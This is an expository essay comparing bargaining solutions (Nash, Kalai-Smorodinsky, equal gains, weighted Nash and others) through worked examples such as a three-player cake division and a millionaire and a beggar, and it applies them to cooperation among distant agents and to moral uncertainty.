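In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined two highly rational people who are equally good at bargaining and know each other's tastes. In his main example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife in return. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and gets goods worth 20 to him, so he gains 12. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him and gets goods worth 9 to him, so he gains 5.

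Nash's rule chooses this trade because it has the largest product of gains, 12 × 5 = 60. In general, if *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the parties' utilities and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they get without a deal, the rule maximises (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂) among the outcomes at which neither loses. With more parties, it maximises the product of all their gains. This can give a different result from maximising the sum. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so giving it to Jack reduces the total gain from 18 to 17, but it raises the product from 14 × 4 = 56 to 60.

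A small concession raises the product if it increases one party's gain by a larger percentage than it reduces the other's. Percentages don't depend on units, so the rule needs no common scale. For Alice and Bob, it chooses the deal in which each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's aims, the same deal that Shapley's exchange rates selected.

Kıbrıs lists four axioms that together allow only this rule. The outcome must be Pareto optimal. Parties in interchangeable positions must gain equally. Changing the zero point or unit of anyone's utility function must not change the deal. Removing options that the parties did not choose must not change the deal either. This last axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, sets Nash's rule apart. Nash argued for it by saying that two people who think a deal is fair should be willing to agree not to consider some of the other deals.

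His proof uses units in which the outcome with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No feasible pair of gains can then add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could mix a small chance of it with a large chance of the first outcome, and the product of their expected gains would exceed 1, the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric square with one side on the line where gains add up to 2. If everything in the square were feasible, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require a gain of 1 for each party. Removing the options that are not feasible leaves this choice the same, because none of them was chosen.

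Nash's rule splits the total gain equally when the parties have a common currency. If Bill and Jack could also pay each other, and a dollar were worth one unit of utility to both, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack $5. Each would then gain 9 units.

### Equal fractions of the largest possible gain

Critics of the independence axiom think that options nobody chooses can still matter, because they affect what each party could reasonably hope for. Suppose two parties can choose gains of 100 and 0, 0 and 100, or 75 and 75, or any gamble among these. Nash's rule gives each of them 75. If a new deal then offers the first party 100 and the second 70, Nash's rule chooses it, because the product of their gains rises from 5,625 to 7,000. The second party gets 5 less, even though every earlier option is still available and she can now get 70, rather than nothing, when the first party gets 100.

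*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) showed that four axioms still lead to a unique rule for two parties when individual monotonicity replaces independence and Nash's other three stay the same. This axiom requires that a party not end up with less when the feasible set grows but the other party's best possible payoff stays the same.

The resulting rule gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the best payoffs the parties could hope for, it picks the Pareto optimal outcome at which (*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*m*₁ − *d*₁) equals (*u*₂ − *d*₂)/(*m*₂ − *d*₂). In the example, both parties can hope for 100 before and after the change, so they still gain equally. With the new deal available, each party's gain rises from 75 to about 77, through a gamble between that deal and the one that gives everything to the second party.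 Like Nash's rule, this one needs no common scale, since changing a party's unit changes its gain and its largest possible gain in the same proportion.

With three or more parties, equal fractions can be wasteful. Suppose A and B have to share one cake, while C can have a second cake that only C likes. Equal fractions would give everyone half a cake and throw away half of C's. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, modified the rule to make the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, which lets C have all of the second cake.

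### Equal gains

The egalitarian solution makes the parties' gains equal (*u*₁ − *d*₁ = *u*₂ − *d*₂, and likewise for any further parties) and as large as possible. It belongs to a family of rules, introduced in Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), that keep the parties' gains in a fixed proportion. These rules satisfy a stronger kind of monotonicity, under which adding options never makes anyone worse off, even if the new options change what the parties could hope for. But they violate Nash's requirement that the choice of units not affect the outcome. The parties must already have a common scale, and if they change it, the deal changes too.

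According to *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism*, Kalai's argument for these rules relies on another property, which is that parties should reach the same result whether they negotiate everything at once or reach a limited agreement first and then negotiate the rest from there.

Suppose two firms, A and B, can sign a small contract under which their gains add up to at most 2. All three rules give each firm 1. A larger contract would allow any gains for which A's gain plus twice B's is at most 6. If the firms negotiate the larger contract directly, both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule give A 3 and B 1.5. If they sign the small contract first and bargain from there, both rules give A 2.5 and B 1.75. Under these two rules, the firms would therefore also disagree about how to negotiate, since A would want one negotiation and B would want two. The equal-gains rule gives each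 firm 2 either way.

The egalitarian solution can waste things when there are more than two parties, for the same reason that equal fractions can. In the example with A, B and C, it too leaves half of C's cake uneaten.

### The cakes again

Each rule chooses a definite division in Oesterheld's cake problem, in which player 1 prefers vanilla, player 2 prefers strawberry and player 3 likes both equally.

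In the divisions that matter here, player 1 eats only vanilla, player 2 eats only strawberry, and player 3 eats the rest of the six cakes. Each unit of utility takes half a vanilla cake for player 1 and a quarter of a strawberry cake for player 2. Player 3 therefore gets *u*₃ = 6 − *u*₁/2 − *u*₂/4, so 2*u*₁ + *u*₂ + 4*u*₃ = 24. No feasible division gives a weighted sum higher than 24. The starting utilities of 3, 3 and 1 give a sum of 13, so the players' gains *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ satisfy 2*g*₁ + *g*₂ + 4*g*₃ = 11.

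Nash's rule maximizes the product of the gains. Positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so 2*g*₁, *g*₂ and 4*g*₃, which sum to 11, must each be 11/3. The gains are 1.83, 3.67 and 0.92.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain, which is the most they can gain without leaving anyone else worse off than at the start. Player 1 does best when player 2 gets three quarters of a strawberry cake and player 3 gets a whole one, which keeps both at their starting utilities. Player 1 then has a quarter of a strawberry cake and all the vanilla, for a utility of 8.25 and a gain of 5.25. Similar calculations give a largest gain of 6.5 for player 2 and 2.75 for player 3. If each player gets a fraction *t* of their largest gain, then 10.5*t* + 6.5*t* + 11*t* = 11, so *t* is 11/28, or about 39 percent. The gains are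 2.06 for player 1, 2.55 for player 2 and 1.08 for player 3.

For equal gains, 7*g* = 11, which gives the division worked out earlier, with a gain of 1.57 for each player.

| Rule | Player 1 has | Player 2 has | Player 3 has | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest plain sum | 4 vanilla | 2 strawberry | nothing | 5, 5, −1 |
| Nash | 2.42 vanilla | 1.67 strawberry | 0.33 strawberry, 1.58 vanilla | 1.83, 3.67, 0.92 |
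| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2.53 vanilla | 1.39 strawberry | 0.61 strawberry, 1.47 vanilla | 2.06, 2.55, 1.08 |
| Equal gains | 2.29 vanilla | 1.14 strawberry | 0.86 strawberry, 1.71 vanilla | 1.57, 1.57, 1.57 |

All three rules make everyone better off, unlike the plain sum. But player 1 does best under Kalai-Smorodinsky, player 2 under Nash, and player 3 under equal gains, so the players now disagree about which rule to use.

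Parties can disagree even about how to apply a single rule. Kıbrıs defines a party's largest possible gain as above, counting only outcomes that the others would accept. Treutlein counts every feasible outcome, including those where one player eats all six cakes. Under Treutlein's definition, the largest gains are 7, 9 and 5, and the rule gives the players 1.79, 2.30 and 1.28. Player 1 would then prefer Nash's rule.

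The egalitarian solution also depends on the scale of each player's utilities. If player 1's tastes are written as ½*s* + *v* instead of *s* + 2*v*, equal gains on the new scale mean that he gains 2.44 on the old one, while the others gain 1.22 each. The other two rules choose the same divisions as before.

### From a division to a box of cake

The weights that support the Nash division are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 4, the same as those that support the equal-gains division. Each player's Nash gain multiplied by their weight is 3.67, so the division is both efficient and equitable in Shapley's sense under the same weights.

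But the weighted sum is 24 under all three rules, so the weights alone don't tell the players which division to aim for.

Choosing a division doesn't fully settle what each player should give, either. In Treutlein's example, each of two players can distribute one unit of utility in any way, including giving one player more than 1 and the other a negative amount. Nash's rule gives each player 1 in total. They can reach this if both split their unit evenly, or if each gives themselves 2 and the other −1. If player 1 chooses the uneven split and player 2 the even one, player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets −0.5, which is worse than no deal. Treutlein expects, though, that a simple plan such as the even split will often stand out.

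The cake problem also has a plan like that. To reach the Nash division without anyone receiving a flavour they are also giving away, player 1 must send his strawberry cake to player 2, and player 3 must send two thirds of his strawberry cake to player 2. Player 2 must send 1.42 vanilla cakes to player 1 and 1.58 to player 3.

Players who stick to direct plans of this kind don't have to agree on the rule. Under all three rules, player 1 sends player 2 his strawberry cake and keeps his vanilla. Suppose player 2 divides her vanilla as Nash's rule requires, while player 3 aims for equal gains and sends only a seventh of his strawberry cake. The players then gain 1.83, 1.57 and 1.44. Nothing is wasted, and every other mixture of the three rules also leaves everyone better off than at the start. In this problem, using some reasonable rule and avoiding roundabout shipments matters more than choosing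 the same rule.

Only player 3 still has an incentive to choose selfishly, because he decides how much strawberry to keep. Player 2 sends away all her vanilla under every rule, so her choice of rule cannot affect her own gain.

### Why caution costs a party

Utility functions also describe attitudes to gambles, so Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can give a cautious party less. Kıbrıs illustrates this with a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on a tariff between 0 and 1 that the country will charge on European goods, and both prefer any such tariff to no agreement. If the EU's utility is 1 minus the tariff and the country's utility is the tariff itself, Nash's rule sets the tariff at 1/2.

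This is like dividing one unit of something. Suppose the country is more cautious, so that its utility is the square root of its share. It would then be indifferent between a quarter of the unit for certain and an even chance of all or nothing. At an equal split, moving a hundredth of the unit to the EU raises the EU's utility by 2 percent but lowers the country's by only about 1 percent. The product of their utilities therefore rises, and further transfers keep raising it until the EU has two thirds of the unit.

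The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves the split less. Each side's largest possible gain is 1, so the rule gives them equal utilities. If the EU's share is *x*, this means *x* = √(1 − *x*), which gives the EU about 0.62. The equal-gains rule gives the same result if the sides accept these two utility functions as a common scale.

Kıbrıs reports that, as a general result under Nash's rule, a party's payoff rises as its opponent becomes more averse to risk. This makes sense as a prediction, because someone who is afraid of losing a deal will often settle for less.

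It is harder to defend as advice. A person may be cautious because they are poor and the first few dollars matter most to them, and the rule gives them less for that reason. Agents who can't communicate don't negotiate at all, so their caution can't make them lose a negotiation.

### Does Nash's rule stand out?

Agents who cannot communicate may care less about which rule is fairest than about which one the others will use. A Schelling point is an option that parties expect each other to pick without communicating because it stands out. Treutlein argues that the Nash solution could be a Schelling point for evidential cooperation in large worlds. He reasons that if humans look for a simple rule with plausible axioms and settle on one, similar agents elsewhere probably do the same.

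He finds it especially appealing that Nash's rule leaves the division unchanged if some parties' payoffs are fixed and the rest renegotiate what remains. In the cake problem, fixing player 3's gain at 0.92 leaves players 1 and 2 with gains for which 2*g*₁ + *g*₂ = 7.33, and the product is again largest at 1.83 and 3.67. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule lacks this property. If players 1 and 2 apply it again with player 3's gain fixed at 1.08, player 1's gain falls from 2.06 to 1.84 and player 2's rises from 2.55 to 2.99, so player 2 would have a reason to reopen the deal.

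The equal-gains rule also passes the test here, so the test singles out Nash's rule only if the result must also not depend on the units used to measure each agent's gains. Agents who have no common scale for comparing their gains have a strong reason to prefer Nash's rule, because it meets this extra requirement.

Models of haggling also support Nash's rule. In the best-known model, the parties take turns making offers, and each rejection carries some chance that the talks will break down. As that chance approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, though unequal patience shifts it towards a weighted version. Treutlein hopes that bargaining without contact would give similar results, but these models don't show that it would.

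The other part of his case is that the Nash solution is more prominent. His Google Scholar searches found more than ten times as many papers on it as on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. He also finds the Kalai-Smorodinsky axioms much more contrived when there are more than two parties.

Treutlein admits that the number of papers may partly reflect the fact that Nash published first and has the more famous name. Two economists on Earth can coordinate on a famous rule whatever made it famous, but an agent in a distant civilisation has a different history, so our citation counts are weak evidence of what stands out there. He replies that a rule as simple as maximising the product of gains will probably be discovered first in many places. That is plausible, but giving each party an equal fraction of its largest possible gain is also a simple rule.

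Another objection is that the product has no direct moral meaning. A sum of utilities on a common scale can represent total welfare, and equal gains can represent equality, but nobody wants a larger product for its own sake. One might defend the product as a compromise between total welfare and equality. *The Nash bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2023) shows that with two parties, the Nash outcome always lies between the outcome with the largest sum and the outcome with equal gains. How close it is to each depends on the parties' utility functions.

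He also shows that this can fail with three parties. Suppose A, B and C are dividing one unit of a good, and the whole unit is worth 4 to A, 3 to B and 1 to C. Maximizing the sum of utilities gives everything to A, so B gets nothing. Equalizing gains gives each party a utility of about 0.63, so C must get 63 percent of the good. Nash's rule gives each party a third of the good, so B gets a utility of 1, more than under either of the other rules.

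Nash's rule is therefore easier to defend as a Schelling point than as a standard of fairness. Even then, it has the weakness Gloor described with his Straightforwardists. If player 2 favours Nash's rule because it gives her the most strawberry cake, her choice is poor evidence of what player 3 will do.

### Taking turns to offer sets of options

*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) proposes a rule for two parties that puts their preferences on a common scale. Each party's score for an outcome is the fraction of all possible outcomes that the party ranks no higher than that one. A score of 0.9 means that the party ranks only a tenth of the outcomes higher. The rule chooses the outcome that makes the lower of the two parties' scores as high as possible.

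Suppose policies run from 0 to 1, Caesar's favourite is 0, Bibulus's is ½, and each man likes a policy less the further it is from his favourite. For Caesar, the policies from ⅓ to 1 are no better than ⅓, so ⅓ gives him a score of ⅔. For Bibulus, the policies from 0 to ⅓ and from ⅔ to 1 are no better than ⅓, so his score is also ⅔. Every other policy gives at least one of them a lower score, so the compromise is ⅓.

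Echenique and Núñez also describe a procedure for reaching it, which they call the multimatum. Caesar proposes a set of policies. Bibulus can either choose one of them or reject the set and propose another that is at least as large. If he rejects it, Caesar must choose from Bibulus's set.

The size requirement stops both agents from being too greedy. Suppose Caesar wants ¼ and offers only policies that Bibulus likes no better than ¼, which are those from 0 to ¼ and from ¾ to 1. This set covers half of all policies, so Bibulus can reject it and offer the half from ½ to 1. Caesar will then choose ½, which is Bibulus's favourite.

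Caesar does better by offering the policies from 0 to ⅓ and from ⅔ to 1. Bibulus likes nothing in this set better than ⅓. If he rejects the set, his own must cover at least two thirds of the policies, so it will contain something at ⅓ or closer to 0, and Caesar will choose that. Bibulus may as well accept ⅓. Echenique and Núñez prove that when both parties reason ahead in this way, the procedure leads to a compromise under fairly general conditions. An arbitrator can enforce the procedure without knowing what either party wants.

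The scores use only each party's ranking of the options. If the options are all the ways of dividing one unit, and every division counts equally, each party gets half, however cautious either is. The method therefore does not penalize caution, but it does not account for how strongly the parties care.

It doesn't remove the need to choose a scale, either. Somebody has to decide how much each region of the options counts, for instance whether policies between 0 and ½ together count as much as those between ½ and 1. Echenique and Núñez show that a suitable choice can make any Pareto optimal outcome the compromise, except outcomes that are already ideal for one of the parties. Equal counting may seem natural when the options are points on a line, but there is often more than one natural way to list them.

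The procedure also works only for two parties, so it can't divide the cakes. It has no disagreement point either. If Caesar could get a policy of 0.1 by acting alone, the compromise at ⅓ would leave him worse off, but the rules don't let him act alone instead. Echenique and Núñez leave a version with an outside option to future work.

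## Should a stronger or more numerous party receive more?

Nash's rule has no term for wealth, but a wealthy party still does well under it. In Oesterheld's example, the millionaire has 99 units of money and gets a utility of 9.95 on her own, while the beggar has 1 unit and gets a utility of 1. Under Nash's rule, they choose the deal with the largest product of gains, in which each spends about 7.6 percent of their money on the beggar's aims. This raises her utility to 10.53 and his to 3.01. More than nine tenths of the money still goes to her aims, because she could have spent almost all of it on them without a deal.

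A stronger party's resources already count once, through the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they never reach a deal. People who think that stronger parties should receive more usually want strength to count again when the parties divide the gains. Strength can also come from numbers, when many agents share one party's aims, or from patience, when one party is better able to wait for a deal. Patience doesn't change the disagreement point, so it can matter only in the division of the gains.

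### Bargaining weights

To favour one party, economists usually use the weighted Nash solution. For two parties, it maximises (*u*₁ − *d*₁)^α × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. With more parties, each gain has its own exponent, and the exponents sum to one. Equal exponents give Nash's original rule. *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) shows that the weighted solutions are the two-party rules that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also has weighted versions (*Rational Bargaining*, 2026).

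Unlike the weights in a compromise utility function, these exponents, or bargaining weights, can stay the same when someone rescales a party's utility function.

When the parties divide money and care only about how much they get, each party's exponent is its share of the surplus. If party 1 has exponent α and gets a share *x*, moving a little money to it raises its factor in the product in proportion to α/*x* and lowers the other factor in proportion to (1 − α)/(1 − *x*). The two effects balance when *x* equals α. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (2020) uses this method for patent licences. Suppose a licence would produce a profit of $100, while without it the patent owner would earn $10 and the manufacturer $30, so the surplus is $60. If the owner's exponent is 0.25, she gets $10 plus $15, a quarter of the surplus, for a total of $25, and the manufacturer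 gets $75. With equal exponents, she would get $40.

For the millionaire and the beggar, weights of 0.99 and 0.01 would match their resources. Each then spends 1 percent of their money on the beggar's aims and the rest on the millionaire's, so the total spent on each person's aims equals what that person brought. Both still gain a little, because spreading the money avoids some of the diminishing returns. The millionaire gets 10.89 and the beggar gets 1.09, which is a gain of 0.09 for him, compared with 2.01 under equal weights.

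The formula gives no reason to choose one set of weights over another. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) calls the weighted solution meaningless without some way of setting the weights, since arbitrary weights can lead to any point on the Pareto frontier.

### How patience becomes bargaining power

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model offers one way to set the weights. Two people, Dana and Eli, take turns proposing how to divide a dollar. Whoever rejects an offer makes the next one a round later. Dana's discount factor is 0.9, which means that a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents to her now. Eli's is 0.8.

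Suppose Dana asks for *x* whenever it is her turn, and Eli offers her *y* whenever it is his. Eli has to offer her as much as she would get by waiting a round for *x*, so *y* = 0.9*x*. Dana has to leave him as much as he would get by waiting a round for 1 − *y*, so 1 − *x* = 0.8(1 − *y*). Substituting the first equation into the second gives 1 − *x* = 0.8 − 0.72*x*, so *x* is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. If Dana goes first, she asks for 0.71 and Eli accepts at once. The split depends on how much each would lose by waiting, even though neither of them waits.

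Going first helps, so Dana gets only 0.64 if Eli makes the first offer. This advantage shrinks when offers come faster, because each rejection then causes less delay. If ten rounds fit into the time that one took before, Dana gets 0.683 when she goes first. As rounds get shorter, her share approaches ln 0.8/(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8), or about 0.68, whoever starts. This is also her share under the weighted Nash solution with weights of 0.68 and 0.32. She gets 2.1 times as much as Eli because delay reduces the value of money 2.1 times as fast for him.

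Treutlein mentions that bargaining power can be derived from discount rates in this way. This helps predict what hagglers will do, but it is hard to see why Eli deserves less for being impatient. He may be impatient because his rent is due. Agents who cannot communicate have no rounds of offers to wait through, so discount rates cannot determine their weights in this way.

### How numbers become weights

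Kalai also derives weights from the number of members on each side. Suppose two parties are dividing one unit of utility, and we add a copy of party 1 with the same interests, so that the copy and the original always get the same utility. If everyone starts from zero, Nash's ordinary rule for three parties maximises *u*₁ × *u*₁ × *u*₂. The same deal maximises the cube root of this product, which is the weighted formula with exponents of ⅔ and ⅓, so the side with two members gets two thirds. Three members on one side and two on the other would give weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and other ratios work the same way. Kalai showed that such copying produces exactly the weighted Nash solutions.

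Treutlein uses a case of this kind to argue against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Players 1 and 2 share a goal, and player 3 has a different one. Each player can produce one unit of utility for their own goal. Without a deal, players 1 and 2 each get 2, since each also benefits from the unit the other produces, and player 3 gets 1. Cooperation creates one more unit, which the players can divide between the two goals.

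Players 1 and 2 share a goal, and player 3 has a different one. Each player could gain at most the whole unit, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives half of it to each goal, for payoffs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. Nash's rule gives two thirds to the shared goal, for payoffs of 2.67, 2.67 and 1.33. (Treutlein prints 2.3 for player 3, but she can't get more than 2.) Treutlein thinks the even division is wrong because two players share one of the goals. If those two had separate goals, each would receive a third of the unit, and together they would have two thirds.

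When players 1 and 2 share a goal and player 3 has a different one, spending on the shared goal benefits both players 1 and 2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each goal half of a one-unit surplus, so all three players gain 0.5. Nash's rule gives the shared goal two thirds, so players 1 and 2 each gain 0.67 and player 3 gains 0.33. Whether the even division is fair depends on what each person is entitled to. If each is entitled to an equal gain, the goals should get half each. If each is entitled to an equal say over how to use the surplus, the shared goal should get two thirds.

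The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can also take into account how many players are on each side. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) considers copies of a player that can divide their side's payoff among themselves in any way. If players 1 and 2 had to divide their side's gain like this, each of the three players could gain at most the whole unit, so the rule would give each a third.

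Treutlein also considers a very large universe with two types of agent. The agents don't know each other's types but know how common each type is. If the types are equally common, each gets 0.5 without a compromise and 0.71 under Nash's rule. If type 1 is three times as common as type 2, the types get 0.75 and 0.25 without a compromise, because three quarters of all agents are working towards type 1's aims. Together they can achieve any pair of utilities whose squares add up to 1 or less. Treutlein applies the weighted Nash solution with weights of ¾ and ¼, which gives the types about 0.92 and 0.39.

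The weights make a large difference to the rarer type. With equal weights, the result would be about 0.88 for type 1 and 0.48 for type 2, so type 2 would gain 0.23 instead of 0.14. Type 1's larger population counts twice in Treutlein's calculation, once in what type 1 gets without a compromise and once in the exponents.

The argument for these weights goes back to Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1972. They wanted the result to stay the same if a type is split into two with the same aims and options, whose probabilities add up to the original probability. Otherwise a party could gain by counting as two, as a firm might by sending two subsidiaries to the negotiations. Weights equal to the types' probabilities meet this condition because the two new types' exponents add up to the original exponent. Treutlein also thinks these weights are reasonable because the more probable type can expect to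 occupy more of the universe.

### Should the gains reflect what a party contributes?

Oesterheld suggests that each value system's gains should probably be proportional to the resources its holders invest. Otherwise, if others in the compromise already promote an agent's values, she may do more for those values by staying out and keeping her resources. Oesterheld therefore considers dividing each value system's gain by some measure of the resources behind it.

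This argument works best for agents who decide independently. If everyone who shares an agent's values reasons as she does, her decision to stay out is evidence that the others will too, and those values may then gain nothing from the compromise. Superrational agents with the same values should therefore compare all of them joining with none of them joining. This gives even agents with very common values a reason to join for less than a proportional share.

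Oesterheld mentions the Shapley value as a possible inspiration for measuring contributions. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the group's total when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join. Suppose the owner of a workshop can earn $60 with one worker and $90 with two, and neither the owner nor the workers can earn anything without the other side. The owner adds nothing if she joins first, $60 if second and $90 if last. These positions are equally common, so her Shapley value is $50. Each worker's is $20.

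The Shapley value gives more to parties who are hard to replace, who are not necessarily the richest. With only two parties, it always splits the gain equally. If one can earn $99 alone, the other $1, and both together $110, each gets half of the extra $10, because neither could produce it without the other. The method also requires a common currency, and Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) recommends it only when one party can give up a unit of utility and another gains exactly one.

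Tomasik ties each party's share to its power, meaning its probability of winning if the parties fought for total control. In his main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them. The two sides are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner can impose its values on the future. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, they can expect 80 from the fight and the welfarists 20, so neither will accept a compromise that gives it less.

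Both can do better by compromising, because they care most about different things. For instance, the welfarists could reduce the number of insects while protecting large animals, which matter most to the ecologists. In Tomasik's calculation, if the welfarists get *w*, the ecologists can get up to 100 − *w*²/100. Nash's rule gives the welfarists about 33 and the ecologists about 89, so the weaker side gains 13 and the stronger side 9. If the chances of winning also served as bargaining weights, the welfarists would get about 26 and the ecologists about 93, and the stronger side would gain about twice as much as the weaker.

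According to Tomasik, compromises inevitably give more to the powerful, however unfair that seems to people who believe in equal votes. His argument supports giving the ecologists at least 80, since they would prefer to fight if offered less. It doesn't show that they should also get most of the remaining gains. They might get more by threatening to do damage if the talks fail, but whether threats should count is a separate question.

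An agent can also contribute more to a compromise without becoming more powerful. Tomasik imagines one agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and another that wants staples. The first is twice as likely to win a fight, so it would get two thirds of the resources. Then someone invents a staple that can hold paperclips inside it. The staple maker can now offer to put paperclips in its staples in return for more than a third of the resources, although it is no more likely to win than before.

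Chances of winning are also hard to agree on. Each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and Tomasik wouldn't want a small but growing movement to settle early on the basis of its current size. Agents in distant parts of the universe can't fight each other, so chances of winning have no clear meaning for them.

The main moral objection to rewarding strength is that much of it comes from luck. The workshop owner may have inherited the workshop, and an agent does nothing to deserve having popular values. Weak parties may also have more at stake. Under Nash's rule, the beggar's utility triples while the millionaire's rises by 6 percent. Weighting the two by their resources takes away nearly all of the beggar's gain to give the millionaire about another 3 percent. Oesterheld's rules of thumb include favouring the prominent value systems that have the most at stake in a decision. They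 also include, when a chance arises to serve values that one can rarely serve, giving those values extra attention, because their holders would otherwise have little reason to take part.

Treutlein mainly worries about parties that contribute very little but gain a lot. Nash's symmetry axiom doesn't distinguish them from other parties, because it depends on what the parties can achieve together and not on who produces it. Treutlein thinks contributions should matter for fairness, but rather than measure each party's power, he would require a deal that no group could improve on by leaving the others out. This requirement protects the main contributors.

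### The slug and the galaxy

Stuart Armstrong designed a rule for parties with extremely unequal power. In his *Gains from trade* (2013), the New Republic, which controls a galaxy, meets a slug that owns at most one leaf. If they put their utility functions on a common scale without considering power, the slug will receive a sizeable part of the galaxy's production. Armstrong expects the Republic to refuse. He adds that even someone who finds the result fair should remember that the Republic's preferences combine those of countless individuals.

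His "mutual worth" rule measures power by what each party would gain from controlling the other's decisions. It scales each party's utility so that 0 is what the party gets without a deal and 1 is what it would get if it also controlled the other's decisions. The parties then maximise the sum of their scaled utilities. The Republic could gain only a leaf while the slug could gain a galaxy, so the rule multiplies the Republic's utilities by an enormous number and shrinks the slug's to almost nothing. The Republic's preferences therefore dominate the sum.

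The rule works well for the millionaire and the beggar. The millionaire would gain 1 by controlling the beggar's money, and the beggar would gain 9.95 by controlling hers, so her utility gets 9.95 times the weight of his. Each then spends 1 percent of their money on the beggar's aims, as they would under the weighted Nash solution with weights proportional to their resources.

However, the rule can leave a party worse off than having no deal. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai described two people who both value resources at a constant rate, one of whom owns slightly more. If she owns 1.01 units and he owns 1, she could gain at most 1 and he could gain at most 1.01. After rescaling, each unit counts for slightly more when she owns it, so she gets everything. If he had been slightly richer instead, he would have got everything. Another commenter noticed that she should then turn down a gift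 that benefits them both if it would make him the richer one.

Armstrong accepts that parties can lose. He argues that they don't know whom they will meet, so they can expect to win from the rule about as often as they lose, and to win more on average than under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. But most agents have some idea of how powerful they are. Wei Dai gives the example of someone who is equally likely to meet a slightly richer person, in which case she loses all she owns, or a person with almost nothing, in which case she gains very little. Armstrong agrees that she would prefer Nash's rule.

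Treutlein rejects the mutual worth rule mainly because he thinks a compromise should benefit everyone who takes part. The rule also doesn't stop a party that contributes little from gaining a lot when there are more than two parties. He doesn't see maximising a sum as an advantage, since every Pareto optimal deal, including the one Nash's rule selects, maximises some weighted sum. If the parties are uncertain about who they will meet, Treutlein would include that uncertainty in their expected utilities and apply Nash's rule to those.

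### Moral theories as unequal parties

The case for unequal weights is much stronger when the parties are moral theories. Someone unsure which theory is right can imagine the theories bargaining over what to do, and it would be strange to give a theory she considers 1 percent likely the same influence as one she considers 99 percent likely. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) use the weighted Nash solution with her credences (degrees of confidence) as the exponents.

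The weighted Nash solution avoids a problem with following only the theory one finds most likely. Suppose someone has 40 percent credence in one theory and 60 percent in another, then decides that the second is really two almost identical theories with 30 percent each. If she follows only the most likely theory, she has to switch to the first. Under the weighted Nash solution her choice stays the same, because the exponents of the two versions add up to 0.6.

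It is less clear what the disagreement point should be, since nothing happens if theories fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst available result for each theory. If two theories rank two options in opposite ways, the solution is then a lottery that gives each theory's favourite a probability equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. A good third option can replace the lottery. Suppose option A is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, option C is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and option B is worth 0.7 to both. The weighted Nash solution is B for any credence in the first theory between 30 and 70 percent.

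The lottery could serve as the disagreement point, but then the credences would count twice. Suppose someone facing the options in Tomasik's example has 80 percent credence in deep ecology and 20 percent in animal welfarism. The worst-result disagreement point leads to about 33 for animal welfarism and 89 for deep ecology, while the lottery leads to about 26 and 93. These match the earlier results from counting power once and twice, respectively.

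The main rival approach multiplies each theory's valuation of an option by the credence in that theory and adds up the results. This requires a common scale, and a very unlikely theory can determine the choice if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. The bargaining approach is less prone to this problem, because multiplying all of one theory's values by a million does not change the outcome. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of its rival, but in the published version (2024) they call it an open question which of the two is better.

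Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes another way to let credences count. Each theory gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in it, and the theories can then trade. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives an easy case, in which a donor is torn between a theory that favours global health charities and one that favours charities for the long-term future. If her credence in the first theory is 60 percent, one natural proposal is that she should give 60 percent of her donations to global health.

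The weighted Nash solution also splits the money 60 to 40 if both theories value every dollar equally and the disagreement point is no donation at all. But if the value of donations to the future grows only with the square root of the amount, global health gets 75 percent, although her credences haven't changed. If each theory instead owns its share of the money from the start, the split stays at 60 to 40, because neither theory would gain by giving its money to the other's charities.

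## What counts as the outcome without a deal, and may threats shape it?

Suppose Ana and Ben can each earn $20 alone or $100 together. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules all give each of them $20 plus half of the extra $60, or $50. Now suppose that Ben would take Ana's $20 by force if they failed to agree. He would then have $40 and she would have nothing, so the same rules give him $70 and her $30. Ben gains $20 from the threat without having to carry it out.

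Any rule that measures gains from the disagreement point carries over any unfairness in that point. The political theorist Brian Barry made this objection to theories that equate justice with mutual advantage. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 127* explains his view that the parties' unequal positions corrupt such agreements from the start, so freely accepting the terms doesn't make them just.

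Bargainers can't ignore the disagreement point, though, because a party that can do better alone will leave. They have to decide which facts about the outcome without a deal should count.

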